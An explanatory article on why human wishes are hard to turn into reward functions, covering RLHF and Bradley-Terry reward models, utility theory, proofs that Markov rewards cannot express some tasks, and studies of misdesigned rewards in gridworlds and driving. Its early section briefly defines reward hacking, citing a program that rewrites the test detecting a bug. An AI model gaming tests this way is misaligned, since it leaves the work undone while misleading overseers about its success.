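# Why human preferences are hard to specify as a reward

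## How human wishes become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system does something and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For decades engineers used it mostly on games and on machines such as robots. Since about 2022, AI companies have also used it to turn language models, programs that continue a text word by word, into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone has to supply the score. In chess, it comes mostly from the rules. For an assistant that drafts letters, fixes code and talks people through bad news, the score has to stand in for what people want, which has no built-in numerical measure.

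A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what a system does, which training then tries to make as large as possible. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation; in an assistant, the policy is the language model itself, with its probabilities for each next word. Many tasks run over several steps, and there training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models, writes the average return of a policy in the standard way:

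J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and E is an average over all the ways an attempt might go. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at step 2 adds 8.1 to the return. A constant risk is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways the designer did not want. For example, a program that should fix a bug might rewrite the test that detects the bug.

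Suppose someone asks an assistant to "explain this diagnosis to my father". The person wants several things that the request leaves mostly unstated. The explanation should be accurate, help the father understand what he has, and leave him no more frightened than the facts warrant, and probably no less. He may be a retired engineer who would resent a children's-book tone, or he may have left school at fourteen, and the assistant can't tell from the request. Before any of these wishes can affect training, they have to be reduced to a single number for a single answer, such as 1.8.

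### Four ways to supply the number

The oldest way to specify a reward is to write a formula. A robot arm might get more reward the closer its hand is to a cup, minus a small penalty for the energy it uses. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that most of the field's successes before ChatGPT were in games and control problems with a finite notion of success, such as using the least energy over a run. A formula for the diagnosis could add points for short sentences and deduct them for rare words, but it would measure something close to readability, so an answer could get full marks while naming the wrong disease.

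An automatic check replaces the formula with a program that tests, for example, whether the final answer matches the known solution or whether the code passes its unit tests, the small programs that try it on known cases. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models this way, advises readers to make a task verifiable if they possibly can. The program gives the same score every time and takes very little compute, and the designer can work out in advance what behavior it will encourage. A learned score is only an approximation, and a model in training can more easily exploit its errors. But a program can check very little about the diagnosis, perhaps only the length of the answer or whether the name of the illness appears. Even in mathematics, checking the answer leaves part of the reward undecided.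 *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that knowing an answer is correct does not determine whether to reward style or shorter reasoning as well, or by how much.

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a person or, more often, a second language model uses to grade an output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed using rubrics for training on tasks that have no single right answer. The total score is usually the sum of the answer's scores on each criterion, each multiplied by that criterion's weight, according to Shan and Shao (2026) in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Some versions also give negative weights to things the answer should avoid, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

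Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a rubric score with two other scores. Suppose the rubric for the father's diagnosis has three criteria: the answer names the illness correctly (weight 3), explains every medical term (weight 2) and covers what happens next (weight 1). The judge model returns "yes", "part" and "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0, so the rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. The person also asked for fewer than 200 words, and a program confirms that the answer is short enough, which scores 1. The judge model then rates the whole answer 7 out of 10, or 0.7. With equal weights, the reward is the average of the three scores, 0.79.

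Weng and colleagues trained four models on rewards of this kind and raised their average scores on five tests of instruction following and writing by 4.7 to 8.7 points. No person compared any answers along the way. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone. So whatever the father needs enters the number only as far as GPT-5 and the judge model can infer it from five or six words. (Written criteria have other faults, which are a subject of their own.)

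Developers can train a reward model without writing down criteria for a good answer. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train the model on those judgements to predict a reward for behaviour that nobody has judged. Lambert illustrates the appeal of this method with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could choose between them, though few could write down a standard and no test could establish which is better.

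Developers in 2026 use all four and mix them. Automatic checks dominate in mathematics and coding, while rubrics have spread to open-ended work such as writing and advice. Hand-written formulas still have minor uses. For example, the report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes length penalties that differ between quick and thorough reasoning modes. According to the same report, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check and had the model under training judge its own outputs, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

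Human comparisons remain important despite the example of DeepSeek. Lambert's *Lecture 7* describes judgements by AI models as the default by now, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI one less than a cent. Yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert adds that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still go through large amounts of training on human feedback, though outsiders mostly cannot tell how much.

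Some companies also write down what they want in general terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its assistant, and describes its own role in training as crucial. Anthropic says the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed for the values in that constitution. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, except that a constitution applies to every request and a rubric to only one.

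### Learning the reward from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, means collecting judgements, fitting a reward model to them, and training the system to score highly on that model. OpenAI established this method in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the RLHF Book explains the steps.

The process begins with a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 produces the right name and then unrelated web-page text. Developers first train such a model on examples of good answers until it replies like an assistant.

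Next, the model writes two answers to the request about the diagnosis. Answer A explains in plain words that the father's heart pumps less strongly than it should, that tablets help, and which symptoms mean he should go back to the doctor. Answer B gives the same facts in the vocabulary of the hospital letter. An annotator, a person whom the developer asks to compare or rate outputs, picks A. The annotator is usually not the person who made the request, and has never met the father. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Annotators often also mark how much better the preferred answer is, but Lambert notes that the most common practice is to discard this and keep only which answer won.

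Next the developers fit the reward model. They take a language model, usually the assistant from the first stage, and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. To get from "A won" to a number they need an assumption about how choices relate to rewards, and nearly all of them take it from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a hidden strength, and makes the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of the two strengths combined. If the strength is the exponential of a reward r, this becomes

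P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A at 1.8 and answer B at 0.8, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so it predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. With no gap the chance is 50%, and with a gap of 2 it is about 88%.

Training penalises the reward model for bad predictions. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the average penalty over all comparisons. This widens the gaps between scores where annotators agree with the model's ordering and narrows or reverses them where they disagree.

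Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Because annotators compare answers to the same request, their choices also give no basis for deciding whether a 1.8 for explaining a diagnosis is better or worse than a 1.2 for a poem. The formula gives the same gap whether every annotator would pick A about 73 times in 100, or 73 annotators in 100 would pick A every time and the other 27 never would.

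In the last stage the assistant writes answers to a large stock of requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant's probabilities towards the kind of answer that scored well. Each complete answer gets one score, so the return over many steps shrinks to a single reward. Developers also charge the assistant for straying too far from where it began:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

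In this expression, x is the request, y is the answer, and π_ref is the assistant before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly the expression penalises that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and it was fitted to the sort of answers that annotators saw. Without some restraint, training can lead the assistant to produce different sorts of answers, for which a high score no longer indicates quality.

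### When preferences fit on one scale

A single number per answer presumes that a person's preferences have the shape of a number line. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly when they do. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes their theorem as the result that RLHF leans on to justify a single score. It concerns gambles as well as certain outcomes, and that is the relevant case, because training maximises an average over answers that might turn out one way or another. The theorem has four conditions:

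- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or holds them equally good. "I can't compare these" is not allowed.
- Transitivity: a person who holds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also holds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, then mixing the same chance of some third option C into both leaves the preference as it was.

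Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) acts as if they assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and always preferred the gamble with the higher average utility. If preferences violate any of the conditions, no such assignment of numbers exists. This is one reason some preferences cannot be expressed as a reward function.

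The continuity condition shows where the numbers come from. We can assign the best explanation of the diagnosis a utility of 1 and a frightening, mistaken one a utility of 0. If the person would be equally happy with the accurate but jargon-heavy answer or a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, the jargon-heavy answer has a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once it is made, the person's preferences determine every utility in between. Completeness and transitivity alone would be enough to rank a finite list of answers, but the other two conditions are needed to make averaging utilities meaningful.

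RLHF infers the size of a preference from how often annotators choose the less popular option, rather than from choices between gambles, and the theorem does not guarantee that the two measurements agree. An annotator might always pick a plain explanation over a jargon-heavy one but care only mildly, and the Bradley–Terry model would still assign the pair a huge gap. Training then averages these scores as though they were utilities.

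In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace this kind of borrowing through the history of RLHF. Control engineers worked with costs they could measure, such as energy, while psychologists took the idea of reward from experiments on animal behaviour. RLHF applies the engineers' optimisation methods to human preferences. Lambert and colleagues say that one of the assumptions it inherits is that any preference can be quantified. Lambert grants that, in theory, the theorem justifies building a reward from preferences. But it applies to one person whose preferences are complete and settled, and three obstacles keep developers from that situation.

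People cannot write down everything they want, so every formula, check or rubric leaves some of it out. One person's judgements are also inconsistent. They conflict as the wording and the occasion change, even when the things judged are the same or equivalent. Different people disagree about the same behaviour, so a single reward cannot match all their judgements.

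## Preferences that no reward function can express

Even if a single person's wishes are complete and settled, and the designer knows exactly what they are, it may be mathematically impossible to capture them in a reward function.

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose, we can treat it as maximising the average total of a single numerical signal. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004, and researchers now call it the reward hypothesis. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested it mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* and found that it fails for Markov rewards, the standard kind. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, which consists of the state (a description of the current situation), the action the system took, and perhaps the state that followed. Earlier events affect the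 reward only if the state records them.

Whether a reward can express every task depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues consider three possibilities:

- A set of acceptable policies. The designer sorts policies into good and bad, and the reward has to give every good one a higher average return than every bad one. A stricter version also requires the good ones to tie.
- An ordering of policies. The designer might call some excellent, some tolerable and some terrible, and leave other pairs unranked.
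- An ordering of trajectories, meaning particular courses of events. A designer might want a robot to reach its goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that to get halfway in under twenty.

They proved that each of the three includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One small example is enough to show it.

### Eggs and fish

A kitchen robot cooks breakfast and dinner every day, forever, and can serve eggs or fish at each meal. The person it cooks for doesn't mind which food comes at which meal, as long as the two meals differ. The states are "breakfast" and "dinner", and they alternate whatever the robot does.

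A Markov reward for this robot consists of four numbers: b(eggs) and b(fish) for breakfast, and d(eggs) and d(fish) for dinner. The value of a policy is its average return from the first breakfast on, which is a weighted sum of one breakfast number and one dinner number. Breakfasts come at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so their weight is w = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ²). Dinners come one step later, so their weight is v = γ/(1 − γ²). The last column of the table uses γ = 0.5, which makes the weights 4/3 and 2/3. Its rewards are 3 for eggs at breakfast, 3 for fish at dinner and 0 for the other choices.

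| Breakfast, dinner | Wanted? | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, fish | Yes | w·b(eggs) + v·d(fish) | 6 |
| Fish, eggs | Yes | w·b(fish) + v·d(eggs) | 0 |
| Eggs, eggs | No | w·b(eggs) + v·d(eggs) | 4 |
| Fish, fish | No | w·b(fish) + v·d(fish) | 2 |

The two wanted policies together contain the same four terms as the two unwanted ones, so the two pairs have equal totals (in the example, 6 + 0 = 4 + 2). But if both wanted policies scored higher than both unwanted ones, the wanted pair's total would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. Changing γ doesn't help, because the totals match for any weights.

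The example reward ranks one of the two policies the person wants as the best of the four and the other as the worst. Suppose a robot starts out serving fish for breakfast and eggs later, which suits the person. It can raise its return by switching breakfast to eggs, but then it serves eggs twice a day, which the person doesn't want.

Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of squares, where a robot may move in any direction as long as it's always the same one. No Markov reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others. A reward can make "up" worth more on a particular square, but the amount can't depend on which way the robot was already going.

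They also describe a procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. For each acceptable policy, it calculates how often the policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight, so that the policy's value becomes a weighted sum of unknown rewards. It does the same for the near misses, which are unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A standard method called linear programming then looks for rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead of every near miss by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. In the meals example, the near misses are eggs twice and fish twice, and the equal totals keep the margin at zero.

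The procedure is fast, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues ran it on random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 tasks per setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed as a reward. Fewer tasks could be expressed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But a random collection of policies doesn't represent well what a person might want, so we can't infer from these results how often a real designer would run into the problem.

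Designers often don't know the environment in advance, and Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each possible environment but no single reward that works in all of them. For example, suppose a machine with two buttons starts in room A or room B, and its task is to press button 1 in room A and button 2 in room B. In one building, button 1 keeps the machine where it is and button 2 moves it to the other room. Doing the task there means getting to room A and staying, so a reward for being in A works. In another building the buttons are swapped, and doing the task means getting to room B and staying, so no single reward for being in a room works in both buildings.

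The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. The example holds only under that restriction, because a reward of 1 for pressing the correct button in each room would work in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that harder cases exist, and later work on a different class of tasks found some.

### Balance, caution and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined three classes of wishes that people plainly do have.

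In a multi-objective task, each objective has its own reward. For example, a tutoring program might have one reward for progress in maths and another for French, while the parents want it to bring up whichever subject is weaker. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them, and the parents' ranking does not. Suppose one policy achieves average progress of 10 in maths and 0 in French, a second achieves 0 and 10, and a third achieves 4 in both. The parents prefer the third. With a weight of w on maths and 1 − w on French, the third policy scores 4 whatever w is, while the first scores 10w and the second 10(1 − w). At least one of those two scores is always 5 or more, so no weighted sum ranks the third policy first.

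The same theorem rules out strict priorities, such as safety first and speed second, except in trivial cases. A huge penalty can only approximate a strict priority. If a pharmacy robot loses a million points for dispensing the wrong drug and gains one point per second saved, it will accept an extra one-in-a-million risk of a mix-up to save anything over a second. A bigger penalty reduces the risk the robot will accept, but not to zero. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) showed in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that putting safety absolutely first requires a reward made of two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. They concede that such priorities may be uncommon in practice, which seems right, since hospitals and drivers accept small risks to save time every day. They add that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

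Risk-sensitive tasks call for caution about gambles. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a coin toss for $2,000,000, as Skalse and Abate point out, even though the toss is worth $1,000,000 on average. For a one-off choice, a designer could reward the square root of the winnings, so that the certain money scores about 949 and the toss averages about 707. But when money arrives over many steps, the system adds up the square roots of the instalments, which isn't the square root of the total. Skalse and Abate proved that no other formula solves this problem if γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. Any Markov reward that ranks all courses of events as the original reward does must give the same returns, apart from a change of scale, and so the same attitude to risk. Their proof covers every conceivable course of events, so a designer who knows a particular environment in detail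 may still find a reward that works there if many of these are impossible.

Modal tasks concern what a system could do, whether or not it does it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner should always be able to get back to its charging dock. For any one flat, a designer can list the spots from which the dock is out of reach and penalise those. But each flat needs a different list, and drawing one up requires the map that the robot was supposed to learn for itself. Skalse and Abate proved that every task of this kind has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no single reward suits all environments, except in trivial cases.

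All three results require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. If it only has to rank one chosen policy highest, the limit nearly disappears. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, construct such a reward by giving the system a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the chosen policy prescribes, and −1 otherwise. This works for any policy with one definite action per state, but the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little to learn. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

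### Adding memory

A reward function can express the preference in the meal example if the state records what the robot served for breakfast. The state "dinner" becomes two states, "dinner after eggs" and "dinner after fish", and the robot gets a reward of 1 for serving the other dish and 0 for repeating breakfast. Every policy that varies the meals then earns more reward than every policy that doesn't.

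Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why this works. They proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when a person's preferences meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth one about time. If so, the utility u of an experience t followed by a future h takes the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the experience, and the discount γ(t) may vary from one experience to another. Adding the same experience before two futures can shrink the difference in their value but can't reverse their order. The person with the meals does reverse the order, because they prefer fish for dinner if breakfast was eggs but not if it was fish. If the state includes breakfast, "fish after eggs" and "fish after fish" are different experiences and can have different rewards.

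Taken to its limit, this means rewarding whole histories. Bowling and colleagues show that the four older conditions are then enough. At each step, the designer pays the change in the utility of everything so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history up to that point and t is the new step. Adding up these rewards cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the complete history. This also solves the coin-toss problem, because the system can keep a running total of its winnings and receive the change in the square root of that total as its reward.

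So the reward hypothesis holds for anyone who meets those four conditions, provided the reward can depend on everything that has happened. But that dependence makes learning very hard. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of only twenty steps, and a learner will almost never see the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues add that such a reward may be impossible to compute with limited memory.

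Remembering the past also doesn't help with preferences that break the older conditions. The tutoring program's task depends on averages over many attempts, and when safety has absolute priority, there is no break-even gamble. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that a reward function still cannot express goals that a person cannot compare at all. Memory may also fail the vacuum cleaner, for a different reason, because the robot's record of where it has been may not show which spots are traps.

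Full memory is rarely necessary, though. Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, track only what the task requires. A reward machine is a small chart of stages. Events trigger moves from one stage to the next, and the reward depends on the stage. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the machine holds enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so ordinary training methods work. The designer still has to know which events matter, and a machine with a fixed number of stages can't count indefinitely, so it can't express "as many fish dinners as egg dinners, however many weeks go by". *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes a version that can count. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), however, objects to one variant because its rewards can draw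 on the whole history, which in theory makes the machine itself unnecessary.

Linear temporal logic offers another way to specify tasks that unfold over time. It adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and training maximises the chance that a formula is true. The examples in Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, include a pole that always stays upright and a car that eventually reaches its goal. Such formulas are easier to read than most hand-written rewards. But Yang and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, learning comes with a guarantee only when a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the formula is true.

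A task that only requires reaching a goal "eventually" has no deadline, so no fixed number of trials guarantees that a learner can work out how to do it. Suppose one lever opens the door to the goal and another locks it for good, each with a one-in-a-million chance per pull. After a thousand pulls, the probability that the learner has seen either happen is about 0.1%. Otherwise it can only guess which lever is which. More pulls would help, but the chance per pull might be smaller still. Adding a deadline restores the guarantee but changes the task.

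No single method of specifying objectives is best. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them. Reward machines, temporal logic and rewards averaged over the long run can each express tasks that the other two cannot. The most expressive methods can express everything that the methods below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody could train a system on those in general. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists eleven ways of representing goals and marks eight as more expressive than Markov rewards. Abel and Ho attribute the continued popularity of Markov rewards largely to convenience, since these make it easy to compute the value of a policy.

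### One score for a whole reply

Preferences that depend on history are easier to express for an AI assistant than for the kitchen robot. The assistant's state is the entire text so far, including the request and every word it has already written, and the reward model scores the finished reply as a whole. A single score can therefore express "Use British or American spelling, but don't mix them", which resembles the task of always moving in the same direction. Many reward models for robots lack this advantage because they score each step separately, as Subramani and colleagues point out. The number of possible histories is still a problem for assistants, because the reward model has to extrapolate from a limited set of judgements to a practically endless range of texts.

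Some preferences about a single reply are still hard to express as a reward. For example, a user who asks an assistant to tidy a folder may want to be able to undo the changes. Whether a deleted file can be recovered depends on backups that may not come up in the conversation, so the right score could differ between two identical transcripts.

The formal limit applies again when a preference concerns several replies at once. Suppose two people ask the same borderline question about medication, one in formal English and the other in dialect. The developer would accept answering both or refusing both, but wants the assistant to treat them alike. If each reply gets its own score, then, as in the meal example, the two even-handed policies have the same combined score as the two uneven ones, so they can't both score higher than the uneven ones. A developer can therefore reward answering both or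 refusing both, but not equal treatment as such.

A reward function also cannot express a preference for variety. Suppose thousands of parents ask for a bedtime story and the developer wants them to get different ones. If the assistant tells story A half the time and story B the other half, its average score is halfway between the scores of A and B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If A scores even slightly higher, the best policy is to tell A to everyone. If they tie, the mixture scores the same as telling A every time. Subramani and colleagues proved a related result, that a score for each complete history cannot express the wish that something should happen at least half the time, with no preference for more.

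RLHF's penalty for moving away from the earlier model π_ref, however, can preserve some of the variety that model happened to have, though it gives the developer no way to ask for more. With the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the earlier model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model told two stories equally often, and their scores are 1.8 and 0.8. If β is 1, the better story becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other, so the policy still tells both. If β is 0.1, the better story becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

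To reward variety directly, a developer would have to score a batch of replies together, for instance by deducting points when they resemble one another. This applies the memory remedy across conversations and has a similar drawback. The reward for one family's story now depends on what the assistant told everyone else, and an annotator who compares two replies to a single request provides no evidence about how much resemblance to other replies should count.

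## What designers leave out of hand-written rewards

Even when a task has a short, correct reward function, people often write a different one. Knox shows how this happens with a small exercise in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A robot on a grid of squares should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 for every step until it arrives is correct, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step looks equally sensible, but under it the robot does best by never arriving. It can step away from the goal and back again forever, collecting a point each time it comes back.

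Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that the designer expects to lead to success, such as steps in the right direction, as well as success itself. If only success is rewarded, a robot that has never succeeded gets the same return whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Shaping can also be safe. If the robot loses as much reward by stepping away as it gains by stepping closer, it gets no net reward for going round in circles.

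### Thirty experts and a thirsty robot

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had made their most recent reward function. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. They trained a system, looked at what it did, changed the reward and trained again. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people do this.

The task was a simulated robot on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each attempt lasted 200 steps, and the robot's goal was to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. Eating stopped hunger for one step, but it worked only at the food and when the robot wasn't thirsty. Thirst had a 10% chance of returning on each step, so the robot had to keep going back to the water. A reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The correct one gave 1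 when the robot wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it.

Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Calling them experts is a slight stretch, since seven were advanced undergraduates, but 17 were doctoral students and all had at least studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. To check each submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under it and tested whether this policy fed the robot as well as the best policy under the correct reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 16 people (53%) had submitted a reward that didn't describe the task.

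One of the faulty rewards shows what usually went wrong:

| State of the robot | Correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than quenching hunger. This ranking is reasonable, but the robot adds up its reward over every step, so the 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty gives it a reason to stay at the water. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid. On a fairly lucky trip, the robot walks there without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3), eats for ten steps (10 × 1) and walks back thirsty (9 × −1). The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking gives 0.3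 per step, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants chose reward values by weighing how good each state was, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the robot at the water, but still ended up with a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

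The underlying mistake is to confuse what is good in itself with what is good because of its results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in its main example, a reward learned from people who make this mistake leads to severely misaligned behaviour, and that even slight confusion can be enough to cause it.

Nearly all the participants (97%) also shaped their rewards, although the task didn't require it, and most fitted the reward to the algorithm they were using. Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. They then retrained robots on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a reward they had tried and rejected did far better than their final one on at least one algorithm. One person rejected a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without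 hunger during training, out of a possible million, and submitted one that gave about 1,000. Tailoring the reward to one algorithm made sense, because the study offered a $10 bonus for the ten best-performing robots, each trained with its designer's own algorithm.

Computer experiments in the same paper suggest that this kind of overfitting is hard to avoid. Booth and colleagues trained robots on 5,196 different rewards, ranked the rewards by how well fed the robots were, and repeated this with other settings. The correlation between two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, when it would have been close to 1 if the settings made no difference. Some of this is unsurprising, because one setting was the discount, and a discount of 0.5 makes food ten steps away worth a thousandth of food here. But the learning rate, which only controls how strongly each new experience changes the robot's estimates,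 changed the ranking just as much. Switching algorithms had a similar effect on 107 rewards that the participants had written. One of these gave about 232,000 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 steps under another.

A designer who judges a reward by watching a trained robot is also judging the training method. In the July 2025 talk *On Specification Data*, Booth concluded more generally that experts are bad at writing reward functions, even in a trivial setting.

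### A reward that ranks a crash above staying parked

Published research has similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and analysed ten of them in detail. They often had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully described the problem it was solving. Their simplest check compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Anyone would choose the parked car, but of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash matters less.)

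*CARLA* (2017), which introduced a driving simulator that many later papers used, contains one of the seven. Its reward adds up five terms:

- 1 point for each metre closer to the destination
- 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained
- −0.00002 points for each unit of collision damage
- −2 points if the car ends up entirely on the pavement, and proportionally less for an overlap
- −2 points, on the same basis, for the opposite lane

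On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the damage, for a total of about 501. A parked car earns 0, and a car that completes the trip earns 1,003. Knox and colleagues measure damage on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale hardly matters, since the damage would have to exceed 25 million units to cancel the other 501 points. A car that crashes misses the points for the second half of the route, so training still favours cars that arrive, but driving earns more than staying parked however likely a crash is.

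The two rewards that passed this check were still very lenient about crashes. One, for crossing road junctions, deducts 10 points for a crash and 0.01 for each step, and adds 1 for arriving. Knox and colleagues put the total score at −10.1 for a crash, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Driving therefore scores better on average than waiting unless more than about one trip in six ends in a crash. The stricter of the two rewards allows a collision roughly every kilometre, which is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

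These designers surely didn't think crashes were acceptable. One argument for a small penalty is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, and a huge penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also found reward shaping in at least 13 of the 19 papers. Examples include rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes, even though a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. Of the papers they studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight discussed whether it was safe.

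Such a reward is harder to repair than to criticise. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress towards the destination, and began with the fraction of the route covered. This gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second. Passenger comfort, legal penalties and wear on the car also come in different units. Money could be a common unit, since the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But researchers haven't agreed on a standard list of terms, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a wide variety still in use, from penalties for jerky steering to small bonuses for every step without a collision.

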